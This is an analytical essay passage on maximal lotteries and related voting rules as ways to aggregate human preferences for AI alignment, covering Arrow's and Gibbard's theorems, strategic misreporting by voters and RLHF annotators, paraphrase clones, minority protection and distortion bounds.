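*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) proves a different uniqueness result, which AI researchers often cite. The result concerns rules that compare every pair of lotteries on behalf of the group, as Arrow's rules compare every pair of options. Arrow suggested in 1951 that allowing probability distributions might resolve the paradox.

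The theorem makes three assumptions about how individuals and the group compare lotteries:

- Continuity: a small enough change to a lottery does not reverse a strict preference.
- Convexity: someone who prefers both p and q to r also prefers any mixture of p and q to r.
- Symmetry: roughly, the strength of a preference for p over q is the same as the strength of the reverse preference, with the opposite sign.

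Fishburn, who introduced the symmetry condition, was "a bit uncertain" whether it was a testable claim or just a convention. All three conditions hold for people who maximise expected utility and for many who do not.

Brandl and Brandt then require the rule to treat all voters alike, respect unanimous preferences and satisfy Arrow's independence condition. They also require the possible preferences to be varied enough that voters may, for instance, reverse any preference or be indifferent to everything. With at least four options, a rule can meet these requirements only if every voter has pairwise comparison preferences. With at least five, only one rule meets them. It places lottery p above lottery q if p has a positive expected majority margin over q, and the lotteries it places at the top are the maximal lotteries.

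Restricting voters to pairwise comparison preferences excludes most of the preferences that economists usually assume. Consider a voter who ranks a helpful answer over a refusal, and a refusal over dangerous instructions. Under the restriction, this voter must prefer a 51% chance of the helpful answer and a 49% chance of the dangerous instructions to a guaranteed refusal, however bad the dangerous instructions are. Expected utility is compatible with the theorem only if voters sort all options into two classes, acceptable and unacceptable. The rule then amounts to approval voting, in which the option that the largest number of voters find acceptable wins.

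Taking strength of preference into account causes trouble because it lets irrelevant options affect the result. Suppose we put each voter's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and add them up. One voter gives A, B and C the values 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 1/3, 1 and 0. A beats B by 4/3 to 1. If the first voter raises B to 1/2, B wins by 3/2 to 4/3, although the first voter still prefers A to B and the second still prefers B to A. The only change is where the first voter places B between A and C.

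Brandl and Brandt cite experiments by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna that found significant evidence of pairwise comparison preferences. The theorem needs much more than that, because every voter must have them. Such preferences can also run in a circle within one person's mind. Take a voter who ranks a over b over c over d, and three lotteries:

- p gives c for certain.
- q gives a with probability 2/5 and d with probability 3/5.
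- r gives b with probability 3/5 and d with probability 2/5.

This voter prefers p to q, q to r, and r to p.

The group's preferences can be circular too. Between single options, Brandl and Brandt's rule is ordinary majority voting, so the cycle in the essay vote remains, but there is always an unbeaten lottery. The rule gives up Arrow's condition that the result be a ranking. Brandl and Brandt argue, reasonably, that a group needs a best choice, not a complete ranking.

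Maura-Rivero and colleagues call maximal lotteries "the only probabilistic voting system that circumvents Arrow's impossibility theorem". This claim is too strong without its assumptions, some of which they list in an appendix. No rule circumvents the theorem if voters may have any expected-utility preferences. Many rules do if some voters can have more weight than others, which Arrow allowed as long as no voter was a dictator. The uniqueness proof also does not apply when there are only three options, as in the essay vote.

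### Four conditions with one name

AI papers use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for several different conditions, and maximal lotteries do not meet all of them. In the essay vote, for example, removing C raises A's probability from 38% to 100%, because A's majority over B then decides the vote.

Arrow's independence condition concerns the group's comparison of two options. The group prefers A to B by a margin of 16 wherever the voters place C, so majority comparisons satisfy the condition. The condition does not require the probabilities of A and B to stay the same when C is removed.

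If a rule selects a lottery from the full list of options, contraction consistency requires it to still select that lottery after options that had no chance in it are removed. Maximal lotteries also pass this test. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* uses the name "agenda consistency" for this condition together with a matching one for longer lists. John Nash and Herman Chernoff used contraction consistency in the 1950s, and it too was called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

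The economist Amartya Sen used the Borda count to distinguish these two conditions. If C becomes unavailable, we could keep the old scores, so that B still beats A by 111 to 85. Opinions about C would then help decide between A and B, which violates Arrow's condition. Or we could recount with only A and B, so that A wins by 58 to 42. Removing C would then change the winner from B to A, which violates contraction consistency.

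The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the ratio between two options' probabilities should stay the same whatever other options are available. Maximal lotteries fail this condition, since the ratio of A to B goes from 38:46 to 100:0 when C is removed. This matters little, because Luce's condition conflicts with protection against clones. If a model chooses between "cat" and "dog" and we add "feline", the new word should take probability only from "cat", but Luce's condition requires it to take the same proportion from both.

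Maura-Rivero and colleagues use this example to explain why they find that RLHF violates independence, while other researchers, who meant Luce's condition, found that RLHF satisfies it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also describe the clone condition as a special case of independence, which gives the term a fourth meaning. To support their claim that maximal lotteries are robust to irrelevant options, they use a vote that has the same Condorcet winner before and after the extra option is added. The lottery cannot change when the Condorcet winner stays the same, but it can change when majority preferences form a cycle.

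### More support, lower probability

Maximal lotteries fail monotonicity, which requires that an option never suffers when voters move it up their rankings and change nothing else. If 7 of the 27 essay voters who rank A first had originally ranked B over A over C, A would have beaten B by only 51 to 49.

| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven voters rank B over A over C | 2 | 38 | 46 | A 44.2%, B 53.5%, C 2.3% |
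| The same seven rank A over B over C | 16 | 38 | 46 | A 38%, B 46%, C 16% |

When the seven voters move A to the top, A's probability falls by about six percentage points, and C, which they rank last both times, becomes about seven times as likely. C's weight in the cycle is A's margin over B, which the seven voters raise from 2 to 16. A and B lose probability in proportion, so the ratio between them stays at 38 to 46.

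Moving A above B never lowers A's probability relative to B's. This guarantee would do little to reassure people who campaigned for the plain essay and then saw the model write it less often. They would also have a reason to misreport their preferences.

### Paraphrases

The clone condition protects against copies only if every voter ranks them next to each other. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-clones can change a maximal lottery however similar they are. Suppose 1,001 people vote on two principles, and B beats A by 501 to 500, so the lottery gives B 100%. A language model then adds B′, a paraphrase of B. All but one of the voters rank B and B′ next to each other, and the remaining voter ranks B first, A second and B′ third. B′ can then beat B by 501 to 500 but lose to A by the same margin. The three principles form a cycle with equal margins, so each gets a third. A's probability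 has risen from zero to a third because one voter in 1,001 put A between two versions of the same principle. The same jump can happen in an electorate of any larger odd size.

The jump happens only when A and B nearly tie. If B had beaten A clearly, a sufficiently close paraphrase of B would have beaten A too, and A would have stayed at zero. But developers cannot count on clear majorities, and language models produce many paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues note that sampled answers tend to cluster around a few ideas, and that the number of versions of each idea often reflects the sampling more than what people want. Developers can merge exact copies before a vote, but near-copies are harder to handle.

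Standard reward models are also sensitive to near-clones. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. It requires a measure of similarity between responses, so someone must decide which differences in wording matter. Anyone who grouped paraphrases before computing a maximal lottery would face the same decision.

### Four rules compared

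The table uses the basic form of efficiency and considers exact clones. Schulze designed his method to be monotonic and independent of clones, but it fails the two conditions about changes in the electorate.

| Condition | Maximal lottery (margins) | Borda | Schulze | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses any Condorcet winner for certain | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Stays in the Smith set | Yes | No | Yes | No |
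| Reinforcement | Yes, except for some ties | Yes | No | Yes |
| Participation | Yes, for pairwise comparison preferences | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independence of exact clones | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Efficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

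## Can voters gain by misreporting their preferences?

Voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, and sometimes a single voter can do it. In the essay vote, the maximal lottery gives 38% to the plain essay (A), 46% to the essay with the opposing case attached (B) and 16% to the refusal (C). Suppose one of the 27 voters who rank A over B over C swaps A and B on the ballot. A's margin over B falls from 16 to 14, and the lottery becomes A 38.8%, B 46.9% and C 14.3%. By ranking A second, this voter has made their favourite more likely to be chosen and their last choice less likely.

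Most lies make the voter's best and worst outcomes both more likely or both less likely, so whether the voter gains depends on how they compare lotteries.

### Two ways to compare lotteries

Economists usually assume that a voter attaches a utility to each option and prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A ranking does not reveal these utilities, so the strict definition of strategyproofness requires that no voter can gain by lying, whichever utilities fit their ranking. The lottery a voter gets by voting honestly must therefore be at least as likely to produce their first choice as any lottery they could get by lying, at least as likely to produce one of their top two, and so on down the ranking. Economists call this relation stochastic dominance.

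Voters with pairwise comparison preferences prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better outcome. Brandl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a voter who ranks a over b over c. Lottery p selects a or c with probability 1/2 each, and lottery q selects b with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3. A draw from p is better than a draw from q half the time and worse a third of the time, so under pairwise comparison the voter prefers p. Neither lottery stochastically dominates the other, because p is more likely to produce a but also more likely to produce c. If a is worth 1 and c is worth 0, an expected-utility voter prefers p only when b is worth less than 3/4.

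If one lottery stochastically dominates another, a voter with pairwise comparison preferences prefers the dominant one. Any rule that is strategyproof in the strict sense is therefore also strategyproof for these voters. But a rule can be strategyproof for them and still let some expected-utility voters gain by misreporting their preferences.

### Gibbard's theorem

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) uses the strict definition and gives two simple rules that satisfy it. One is random dictatorship, which draws a ballot at random and selects its first choice. If a voter's ballot is drawn, a lie can only replace their first choice with something worse. The other rule draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. There, a lie can change the result only to the option the voter likes less.

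Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of rules that each either depend on only one voter's ballot or can choose only between two fixed options. The proof uses the fact that when a voter swaps two neighbouring options on a ballot, a strategyproof rule can move probability only between those two. If other probabilities changed, some set of utilities would make either the swap or its reverse worthwhile. Maximal lotteries violate this condition, since swapping A and B in the essay vote changed the probability of C.

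Rules confined to two fixed options are inefficient, because every voter might prefer some third option to both. With at least three options, a strategyproof rule that never chooses an option when everyone prefers another must be a mixture of dictatorships. If the rule also treats all voters alike, it must be random dictatorship. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein.

Gibbard called such mixtures "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". Random dictatorship never picks a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Suppose two voters have opposite first and last choices, which they value at 1 and 0, and both value a third option at 0.9. Random dictatorship gives each voter an expected utility of only 0.5. Gibbard also showed that only an outright dictatorship is strategyproof if the rule must never choose a lottery when everyone would prefer another.

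A strategyproof rule cannot always elect the Condorcet winner, but it can give that option some probability of winning. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2024) prove in *Relaxed notions of Condorcet-consistency and efficiency for strategyproof social decision schemes* that, with m options, the highest probability such a rule can guarantee is 2/m. Gibbard's rule of drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them reaches this limit, because the Condorcet winner wins every contest it enters and is in m − 1 of the m(m − 1)/2 possible contests. The guarantee is about 67% with three options and 20% with ten. If the options were the 1,024 constitutions that can be made by choosing any subset of ten draft principles, it would be about 0.2%.

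With ten options, however, the same rule can give almost 18% probability to an option that every voter ranks below the Condorcet winner, if that option beats the other eight. A strategyproof rule can make such options less likely only by acting as a random dictatorship more often. If it never gives them more than 1% when there are ten options, it must act as a random dictatorship at least 90% of the time.

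### A group of like-minded liars

Hoang used pairwise comparison preferences instead and got a better result for the sign version, which uses only the winner of each contest. If there is a Condorcet winner, the sign version elects it, and no group of voters with the same ranking can gain by lying together. Hoang calls a rule with this property Condorcet-proof.

The proof starts from the fact that liars can reverse only the majorities they agree with. If they rank x above the Condorcet winner y, they cannot give x more votes against y. The liars must therefore prefer y to any option that beats it after the lie. The sign version's new lottery must not lose to y, so the options that now beat y must have at least as much total probability as those it still beats. The liars are then at least as likely to get something worse than y as something better.

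Hoang gives an example with 15 voters. Suppose they are voting on three draft principles for how a model should handle medical questions. Under x, the model answers in full. Under y, it answers and adds a caution, and under z, it refers the user to a doctor.

| Voters | True ranking | Reported ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | x over y over z | x over z over y |
| 3 | y over x over z | the same |
| 3 | y over z over x | the same |
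| 2 | z over y over x | the same |

On honest ballots, y beats x by 8 to 7 and z by 13 to 2, so y is the Condorcet winner. Suppose the seven supporters of x then falsely rank y last. The vote between x and y stays the same, but z now beats y by 9 to 6. Since x still beats z by 10 to 5, the majorities form a cycle, with margins of 1 for y over x, 5 for x over z and 3 for z over y.

| Rule | Honest result | Result after the lie | Do the seven gain under pairwise comparison? |
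|---|---|---|---|
| Schulze | y | x | Yes |
| Borda | y | x | Yes |
| Maximal lottery, sign version | y | x 1/3, y 1/3, z 1/3 | No |
| Maximal lottery, margin version | y | x 3/9, y 5/9, z 1/9 | Yes |
| Random dictatorship | x 7/15, y 6/15, z 2/15 | the same | No |

Under Schulze's method, the chain from x through z to y has strength 3, while y beats x directly by only 1, so x wins. The sign version gives the misreporting voters something better than y a third of the time and something worse a third of the time, so they gain nothing. Under the margin version, they are three times as likely to get something better as something worse. Hoang's guarantee therefore does not hold for the margin version, which most AI research on maximal lotteries uses.

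The proof fails for the margin version, which weights each contest by its margin of victory. Since y beats x by only 1 and loses to z by 3, a lottery can give x three times the probability of z without losing to y.

Voters who maximize expected utility can gain by misreporting under either version. Suppose the seven voters assign utility 1 to x, v to y and 0 to z. The sign version's lottery has expected utility (1 + v)/3, which is more than v if v is below 1/2. The margin version's lottery has expected utility (3 + 5v)/9, which is more than v if v is below 3/4. Misreporting therefore helps under the sign version only if voters value the compromise, y, closer to their last choice than to their first, but under the margin version it also helps many who quite like the compromise.

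The margin version still protects against one voter acting alone. Brandl and colleagues prove that if there is a Condorcet winner, no single voter with pairwise comparison preferences can gain by lying under any rule in Fishburn's family, which includes both versions. One voter can change a margin by at most 2, so with an odd number of voters, if the liar reverses one of the Condorcet winner's contests, the winner loses it by only 1. The Condorcet winner still wins by at least 1 against every option the liar prefers to it, so the options the liar considers better than the Condorcet winner cannot have more total probability than those the liar considers worse.

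Hoang also proves that the sign version is the only Condorcet-proof rule among those that use only the winner of each contest. If another such rule chose a different lottery for some set of ballots without ties, some option w would beat that lottery, meaning that the lottery would be more likely to pick an option that w beats than one that beats w. Hoang constructs an electorate in which w is the Condorcet winner, but a group of like-minded voters can produce the same majorities as those ballots by lying. These voters like w less than the options it beats on those ballots and more than the options that beat it. They gain by lying because it replaces w with a lottery that is more likely to pick something they prefer to w than something they like less.

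Another rule based on margins would not solve the problem. Hoang shows that any Condorcet-proof rule of this kind must agree with the sign version when the margins are small and there are no ties. With three options, the margins are small enough if they add up to less than the number of voters. After the lie in the medical vote, they add up to 9 among 15 voters, so any such rule would have to choose each principle with probability 1/3.

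### Groups with different preferences

Hoang's guarantee applies only when all the voters who misreport have the same ranking. No rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can prevent every coalition of voters with different rankings from gaining by misreporting. Hoang proves this with seven voters and four options.

| Voters | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, w, z |
| 1 | z, x, w, y |
| 1 | x, w, y, z |
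| 2 | y, w, z, x |
| 2 | z, w, x, y |

Nobody ranks w first, but it beats each of the others by 4 to 3. The first two voters agree to move w to the bottom of their ballots. Now y and z both beat w, and x, y and z form a cycle, so the sign version chooses each of those three with probability one third. The first voter prefers x and y to w, and the second prefers z and x, so each has a two-thirds chance of an outcome they prefer to w. Under the margin version, each has a four-sevenths chance.

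No other rule that elects Condorcet winners would avoid this. The same seven ballots could have come from three other electorates, each with a different Condorcet winner and with either one voter or two like-minded voters lying. If none of those liars is to gain, the rule must choose x, y and z with probability one third each, and under that lottery the two voters above gain by lying.

The sign version can resist coalitions of any kind when preferences are single-peaked along a line of options. Any voters who gain by lying together must then have favourites on the same side of the Condorcet winner, say to its right. The options that each liar prefers to the winner form an unbroken run starting immediately to the winner's right, and these runs differ only in length. All the liars already prefer the options in the shortest run to the winner, so lying cannot make any of those options beat it.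 As in the earlier proof, the liar with the shortest run cannot gain. Hoang proves a similar result for single-crossing preferences, where the voters can be lined up so that support for one option over another changes at most once along the line.

The margin version lacks this protection. In the medical vote, preferences are single-peaked, with y between x and z, but the seven voters who misreport still gain.

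If preferences are single-peaked, organisers could instead choose the median voter's favourite option, which is also strategyproof. As Hoang points out, they would have to fix the order of the options in advance and refuse ballots that do not fit it. In the essay vote, that would mean refusing the ballots of the 31 people who rank the compromise last. The sign version accepts any ranking and does not require people to agree on an order.

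### Lying when there is no Condorcet winner

Under either version, voters may be able to gain by misreporting when honest preferences form a cycle. Brandl and colleagues prove that some voter can gain under the margin version whenever every possible ranking appears on at least one ballot and every option loses to at least one other in a head-to-head majority comparison. The first condition requires six different rankings with three options but more than 3.6 million with ten, so the theorem would rarely apply to a vote on a long list of draft principles.

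They also drew 2,000 random profiles for each of several electorate sizes and tried every false ballot. As the number of voters grew, the share of profiles in which a voter could get a stochastically dominant lottery by lying approached the share of profiles with no Condorcet winner. Lying helped less often under the sign version, which they tested with five options, because one ballot seldom reverses a majority.

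In a small group, a single lie can have a large effect. In the five-voter cycle described earlier, the margin version gives 60% to a and 20% each to b and c. Brandt and colleagues, in their work on pairwise comparison preferences, show that if one of the two voters who rank b over c over a instead reports c over a over b, c rises to 60% and a falls to 20%. This voter's first choice stays at 20%, while the second and last choices swap probabilities.

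In the essay vote, the 31 voters who rank C over A over B can gain as a group by all reporting A over C over B, the same lie that works for them under the four single-winner rules. A then becomes the Condorcet winner and gets 100% of the probability, which they prefer by pairwise comparison to the lottery from honest votes. Under the sign version, honest votes give each option a third, so the lie gains them nothing by pairwise comparison.

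Misreporting can easily backfire on the 27 voters who rank A first if too many of them do it. Each of the first seven to swap A and B in their rankings makes C less likely to win. But if nine or more swap them, B wins outright, and under pairwise comparison these voters prefer the lottery that results from honest voting.

With four options, one voter can also gain under the sign version. Brandl and colleagues give an example with three voters, whose rankings are:

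- a, d, c, b
- c, b, a, d
- b, d, a, c

Both versions choose a, b and c with probability 1/3 each. If the third voter swaps a and c in their reported ranking, the lottery instead chooses b, c and d with probability 1/3 each. The voter prefers d to a, so the swap raises their expected utility for any utilities that fit their true ranking.

### Could another rule do better?

Some rules are harder to manipulate when there are only three options. One such rule chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives every option an equal chance, which matches the sign version when no two options tie. Brandt and colleagues prove that this rule, with a suitable way of handling ties, is strategyproof for voters with pairwise comparison preferences. Lederer, in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, reaches a similar result for expected-utility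 voters with equally spaced utilities, if the number of voters is odd. This fits the threshold of 1/2 in the medical vote, where voters who value the compromise exactly halfway between their best and worst options gain nothing from the lie under the sign version.

With four or more options, no rule can always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one and also be strategyproof for pairwise comparison preferences. Brandt and colleagues prove this for any odd number of voters from five upwards. They use two profiles that differ in only one ballot. Changing one ballot in either profile can also produce several others that have a Condorcet winner. To prevent voters from gaining by misreporting in those cases, a rule that elects Condorcet winners must give a, b and d a one-third chance each in the first profile, and a, b and c a one-third chance each in the second. But then a voter who ranks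 b over d over a over c in the second profile can produce the first by swapping b and d, which replaces their last choice, c, with their second choice, d.

They also prove that with four or more options, no rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike is both efficient and strategyproof under pairwise comparison, except possibly in very small electorates. This holds even if the rule does not have to elect Condorcet winners. Lederer finds that under expected utility, with at least four options, voters can sometimes gain by lying if the rule always elects the Condorcet winner. This is true however the utilities are spaced, as long as the same spacing is possible for every ranking.

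Under a more lenient standard, a lie counts as successful only if it benefits the voter for every set of utilities that fits their ranking. A rule that chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise gives all options equal chances, meets this standard with any number of options. However, it can select an option that all voters rank below another. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) shows that a rule that always gives equal chances to the options it selects cannot meet this standard, elect every Condorcet winner and exclude every option that all voters rank below another. Maximal lotteries elect every Condorcet winner and exclude such options, but they fail even the lenient standard, as the single voter's lie in the essay vote shows.

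Strict strategyproofness is possible if the ballots always have a Condorcet winner. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, Lederer and Tausch, 2023) proves that electing that winner is then strategyproof for all utilities, and that coalitions cannot gain by lying either. With an odd number of voters, the only other strategyproof rules under which every option can win for certain are dictatorships and mixtures that include them. However, the theorem covers only lies after which the ballots still have a Condorcet winner. The seven liars in the medical vote create a cycle, and organisers who see a cycle cannot tell whether lying caused it.

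### Campaigns and fake accounts

An organised campaign that tells its supporters how to vote resembles Hoang's group of like-minded liars, so the sign version offers some protection against it when there is a Condorcet winner. A campaign can gain under the margin version, but it needs discipline and good information. For example, if only six of the seven lie in the medical vote, the lottery becomes x 1/7, y 5/7 and z 1/7, and they gain nothing under pairwise comparison.

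The lie can also backfire. Suppose the three voters who rank y over x over z instead rank y over z over x. The compromise y still wins if everyone votes honestly, but if the seven lie, z beats both other options and wins for certain, which is the worst outcome for the seven. Publishing running totals during a consultation makes it easier for a campaign to avoid this mistake.

Strategyproofness does not protect against fake accounts, because it is defined for a fixed list of real voters. Maximal lotteries satisfy participation, so a voter with pairwise comparison preferences is never worse off for casting a second ballot under a false name.

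The effect of fake ballots depends on the voting rule. With two options and an honest vote of 51 to 49, three fake ballots for the losing side raise its chance of winning from 0 to 100% under either version of the maximal lottery, but only from 49% to about 50.5% under random dictatorship. If the honest vote is 80 to 20, three fake ballots have no effect under a maximal lottery but add more than two percentage points under random dictatorship. In the essay vote, 47 fake ballots with A first would make A certain to win under a maximal lottery but give it only about a 50% chance under random dictatorship. Identity checks matter under either rule, and under a maximal lottery they matter most in close votes.

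A campaign can add options as well as ballots, although exact clones would not help it.

### Strategic annotators

In RLHF, raters may not know what other raters have said or which comparisons come next, so they would find it hard to plan a lie about one response. But they can consistently favour answers that support their own views, and the reward model then applies what it learned from their ratings to other prompts.

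Idealised RLHF ranks responses by the Borda count, which is easier to manipulate than a maximal lottery in the medical vote. Five of the seven liars can give x the highest Borda score, by 17 points to 16, if they put y last. With the margin version of the maximal lottery, all seven must lie to gain under pairwise comparison.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who want to influence the model's final behaviour. Each annotator's reward function is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and the annotator may answer comparisons as if the weights were different. The developer wants to maximise the average reward across all annotators. The paper examines two methods designed for annotators who disagree and finds that neither is strategyproof. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises a cautious estimate of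 average reward, and MaxMin-RLHF maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator.

Under Pessimistic Social Welfare, one strategic annotator can reduce the average reward almost to zero, even when a much better policy is available. In the paper's example, this annotator disagrees strongly with everyone else and pretends to care a lot about a feature that matters to nobody. The false preference changes the learned policy to benefit the annotator and harms everyone else.

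Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that, with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average reward. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which leaves only dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed options. Random dictatorship can do just as badly. Suppose each of 100 annotators has a favourite answer that is worthless to the other 99, and all of them value a compromise almost as much as their favourite. Choosing a random annotator's favourite then gives about 1% of the compromise's average reward. This is a worst case, and annotators who mostly agree would lose far less.

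To avoid this cost, the paper proposes a method that is only approximately strategyproof, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). It works as follows:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from that annotator's comparisons alone.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. Take the median weight for each feature, for every combination of estimates within the margins of error.
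4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

Using the median limits exaggeration, because an annotator whose weight for a feature is already above the median cannot raise the median by claiming a larger weight. Annotators may still gain by lying because the estimates contain errors, but the possible gain shrinks as they make more comparisons. Making four times as many comparisons halves the paper's bound on this gain, if the larger set covers the range of possible policies as well as the smaller one.

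The bound on the loss in average reward has two parts. The first shrinks as the number of annotators grows, while the second grows with the number of annotators and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each annotator makes. If a developer doubles the number of annotators, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

These guarantees also require that the model can adjust the average level of each feature independently of the others, which is a demanding assumption for a language model. For example, if the features are how safe an answer is and how much detail it gives about a dangerous chemical, adding detail will usually make the answer less safe.

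Other researchers have designed payments that make honest feedback the most profitable choice for annotators. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many real applications. In a public consultation, the payments would also have to outweigh what participants hope to gain from changing the model's behaviour, and the organisers cannot observe how much that is.

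## What happens to minorities and to strong preferences?

A maximal lottery uses chance, but if more than half of voters rank the same option first, that option always wins. If 51 out of 100 voters do so, the other 49 cannot change the result, however strongly they object, whereas random dictatorship would give their first choices a combined 49% chance of winning. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated training on their five-person vote over colours, their method based on maximal lotteries learned to choose the majority's colour with probability close to 1.

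Maximal lotteries use chance only to resolve conflicting majorities, so even in a cycle like the essay vote, an option's probability does not measure how many people rank it first.

### Majorities and permanent minorities

Majority rule is usually defended on the grounds that it gives every vote the same weight. If 49 voters could block what 51 want, each of the 49 would have more power than each of the 51. But this is no reason to prefer majority rule to random dictatorship, which also gives every voter the same weight. One argument for preferring it is that it satisfies more people. With a 70–30 split between two options, majority rule gives 70% of voters what they want, while random dictatorship satisfies 58% on average (0.7² + 0.3²).

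Another argument against sharing power in proportion to votes is that it gives small groups power over everyone else. If 1% of voters want the model to explain how to make a bomb, and the model follows a randomly drawn voter on each request, it will explain this in about one of every hundred such requests. Under a maximal lottery, the model will never explain it as long as most voters prefer a refusal to every other response.

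These arguments are most convincing when different people lose on different questions. If the same 49 out of 100 voters are in the minority on a hundred questions, they lose all of them, whereas random dictatorship would give them their way on about 49. This could easily happen in votes on AI behaviour, where a religious or linguistic minority might lose on every principle that affects its way of life.

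Protecting rights is a different problem. Suppose 95 voters want to let a model tell jokes that demean a group, and the 5 who object are the group's members. The maximal lottery allows the jokes, and random dictatorship allows them 95% of the time, so giving the minority a share of the power doesn't protect it from this particular harm. To do that, organisers have to keep some options off the ballot or give minorities a veto.

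Neither rule accounts for how strongly people hold their preferences. Random dictatorship gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one, and Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that a majority with weak preferences can then do outsized harm to a minority. In their four datasets, the loss in welfare was smaller where majorities were larger.

### Three would-be leaders

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example in which the option that wins every majority vote leaves everyone worse off than drawing lots would. Three people are choosing a leader, and each wants the job. Each values their own leadership at 1 and either rival's at 0. They can also choose to have no leader, which each of them values a little, say at 0.2. This option beats each candidate by two votes to one, because only the candidate votes against it. It is therefore the Condorcet winner, and the maximal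 lottery selects it with certainty. If the three drew lots for the leadership instead, each would have an expected utility of 1/3, which is more than 0.2.

This does not contradict the earlier result that maximal lotteries are efficient, because that result assumes pairwise comparison preferences. Drawing lots gives each person something better than having no leader a third of the time and something worse two thirds of the time, so under pairwise comparison all three prefer to have no leader. They prefer the draw only if they also consider how much better or worse each outcome is, which rankings do not record. If having no leader were worth 0.9 to everyone, the ballots would be the same, but drawing lots would make everyone worse off.

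One reply to the example is that a value of 0 means only that a rival's leadership is the worst of the four outcomes, and it may be far worse than having no leader. Suppose each person would gain *g* by leading, compared with having no leader, and would lose *l* if a rival led. Drawing lots is then worth *g*/3 − 2*l*/3, so it is better than having no leader only if *g* is more than twice *l*. Limited terms and checks on power make *l* smaller, but someone who expects a rival to persecute them would rather have no leader.

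Suppose instead that three religious groups each want a model to argue for their own faith, and the fourth option is neutrality. The maximal lottery selects neutrality. That is the wrong choice only if each group's members would gain more than twice as much from a model that argues for their own faith as they would lose from one that argues for another. That seems unlikely in many societies.

In 2022, Garrabrant proposed a solution that treats lotteries over the options as options too. Each voter gives every option a utility, and the rule uses these to calculate the voter's expected utility for any lottery. The rule then looks for a maximal lottery over these lotteries, which Garrabrant calls a maximal lottery-lottery. It draws one lottery from the lottery-lottery, then draws the outcome from that lottery.

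In the leadership example, an equal draw now beats having no leader by three votes to none. But two of the three would do better still by sharing the third person's chance between them, so the possible splits of the chances form majority cycles of their own. One solution is to choose the three people's chances at random, so that they add up to 1 and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2/3. If a rival split gives a person a chance *y*, that person prefers it with probability at most 1.5*y*. The chances in the rival split add up to at most 1, so it wins at most 1.5 of the three votes on average and cannot beat the solution. Overall, each person leads with probability 1/3.

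Maximal lottery-lotteries depend on voters' utilities, which voters can exaggerate. Garrabrant could not prove that one always exists, because there are infinitely many lotteries and a tiny change in one can reverse a vote. The proposal also does nothing for minorities, since A still wins with certainty if 51% of voters give A the value 1 and everything else 0.

### How much average utility can the rule lose?

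Any rule that uses only comparisons can fail to choose the option with the highest average utility. The rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the rule delivers. A rule with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the best achievable average utility.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the distortion of several alignment methods. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and compares responses with some randomness, according to a Bradley–Terry model. A user prefers x to y with probability

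1 / (1 + e^(−η(u(x) − u(y)))),

where u is the user's utility and η is the sharpness of the comparisons. If η is 0, every answer is a coin flip. If η is 4.6, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time.

The distortion of maximal lotteries is (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)), which is close to η/2 when η is large. No rule can guarantee a lower distortion if each user makes only one comparison. Unregularised RLHF, which has no penalty for moving away from the original model, has a distortion of at least about η when η is large. At η = 4.6, maximal lotteries have a distortion of 2.34, so they deliver at least 43% of the best possible average utility. The best upper bound that Gölz and colleagues prove for unregularised RLHF is the square of 2.34, about 5.5.

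The gap widens if the trained model must stay close to the original. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards a maximal lottery, keeps the same guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η.

Some loss is unavoidable because the probability of preferring a response levels off as the difference in utility grows, so intense preferences count for less than they should. Suppose η is 4.6 and about 10.5% of users need one particular response, such as an answer laid out for a screen reader. They value it at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining users value it at 0 and all others at 0.05. When the special response is compared with any other, the minority picks it 99% of the time and the majority 44% of the time, so it wins half its comparisons overall. All the other pairs are tied too, so no rule can identify the special response from single comparisons,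 even though its average utility is about 0.105, compared with 0.045 for the others. If the majority cared slightly more, the special response would lose to every other response and the maximal lottery would never select it.

The guarantee also depends on people answering more randomly when they care less. Suppose 51% of users value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while 49% value B at 1 and A at 0. In the Bradley–Terry model with η = 4.6, the 51% are almost indifferent and choose nearly at random, so B wins 73% of comparisons and the maximal lottery selects it. But if the 51% consistently say they prefer A, as people normally would on a ranked ballot, A wins and average utility is about 0.005 instead of 0.49. The formula allows for this because its value grows without limit as η rises, but the result therefore offers little reassurance about a vote in which people rank draft constitutions after careful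 thought.

The model also assumes that η is the same for everyone and that utilities can be compared between people. It treats each prompt separately, so it does not cover mistakes an AI system makes when generalizing to new prompts.

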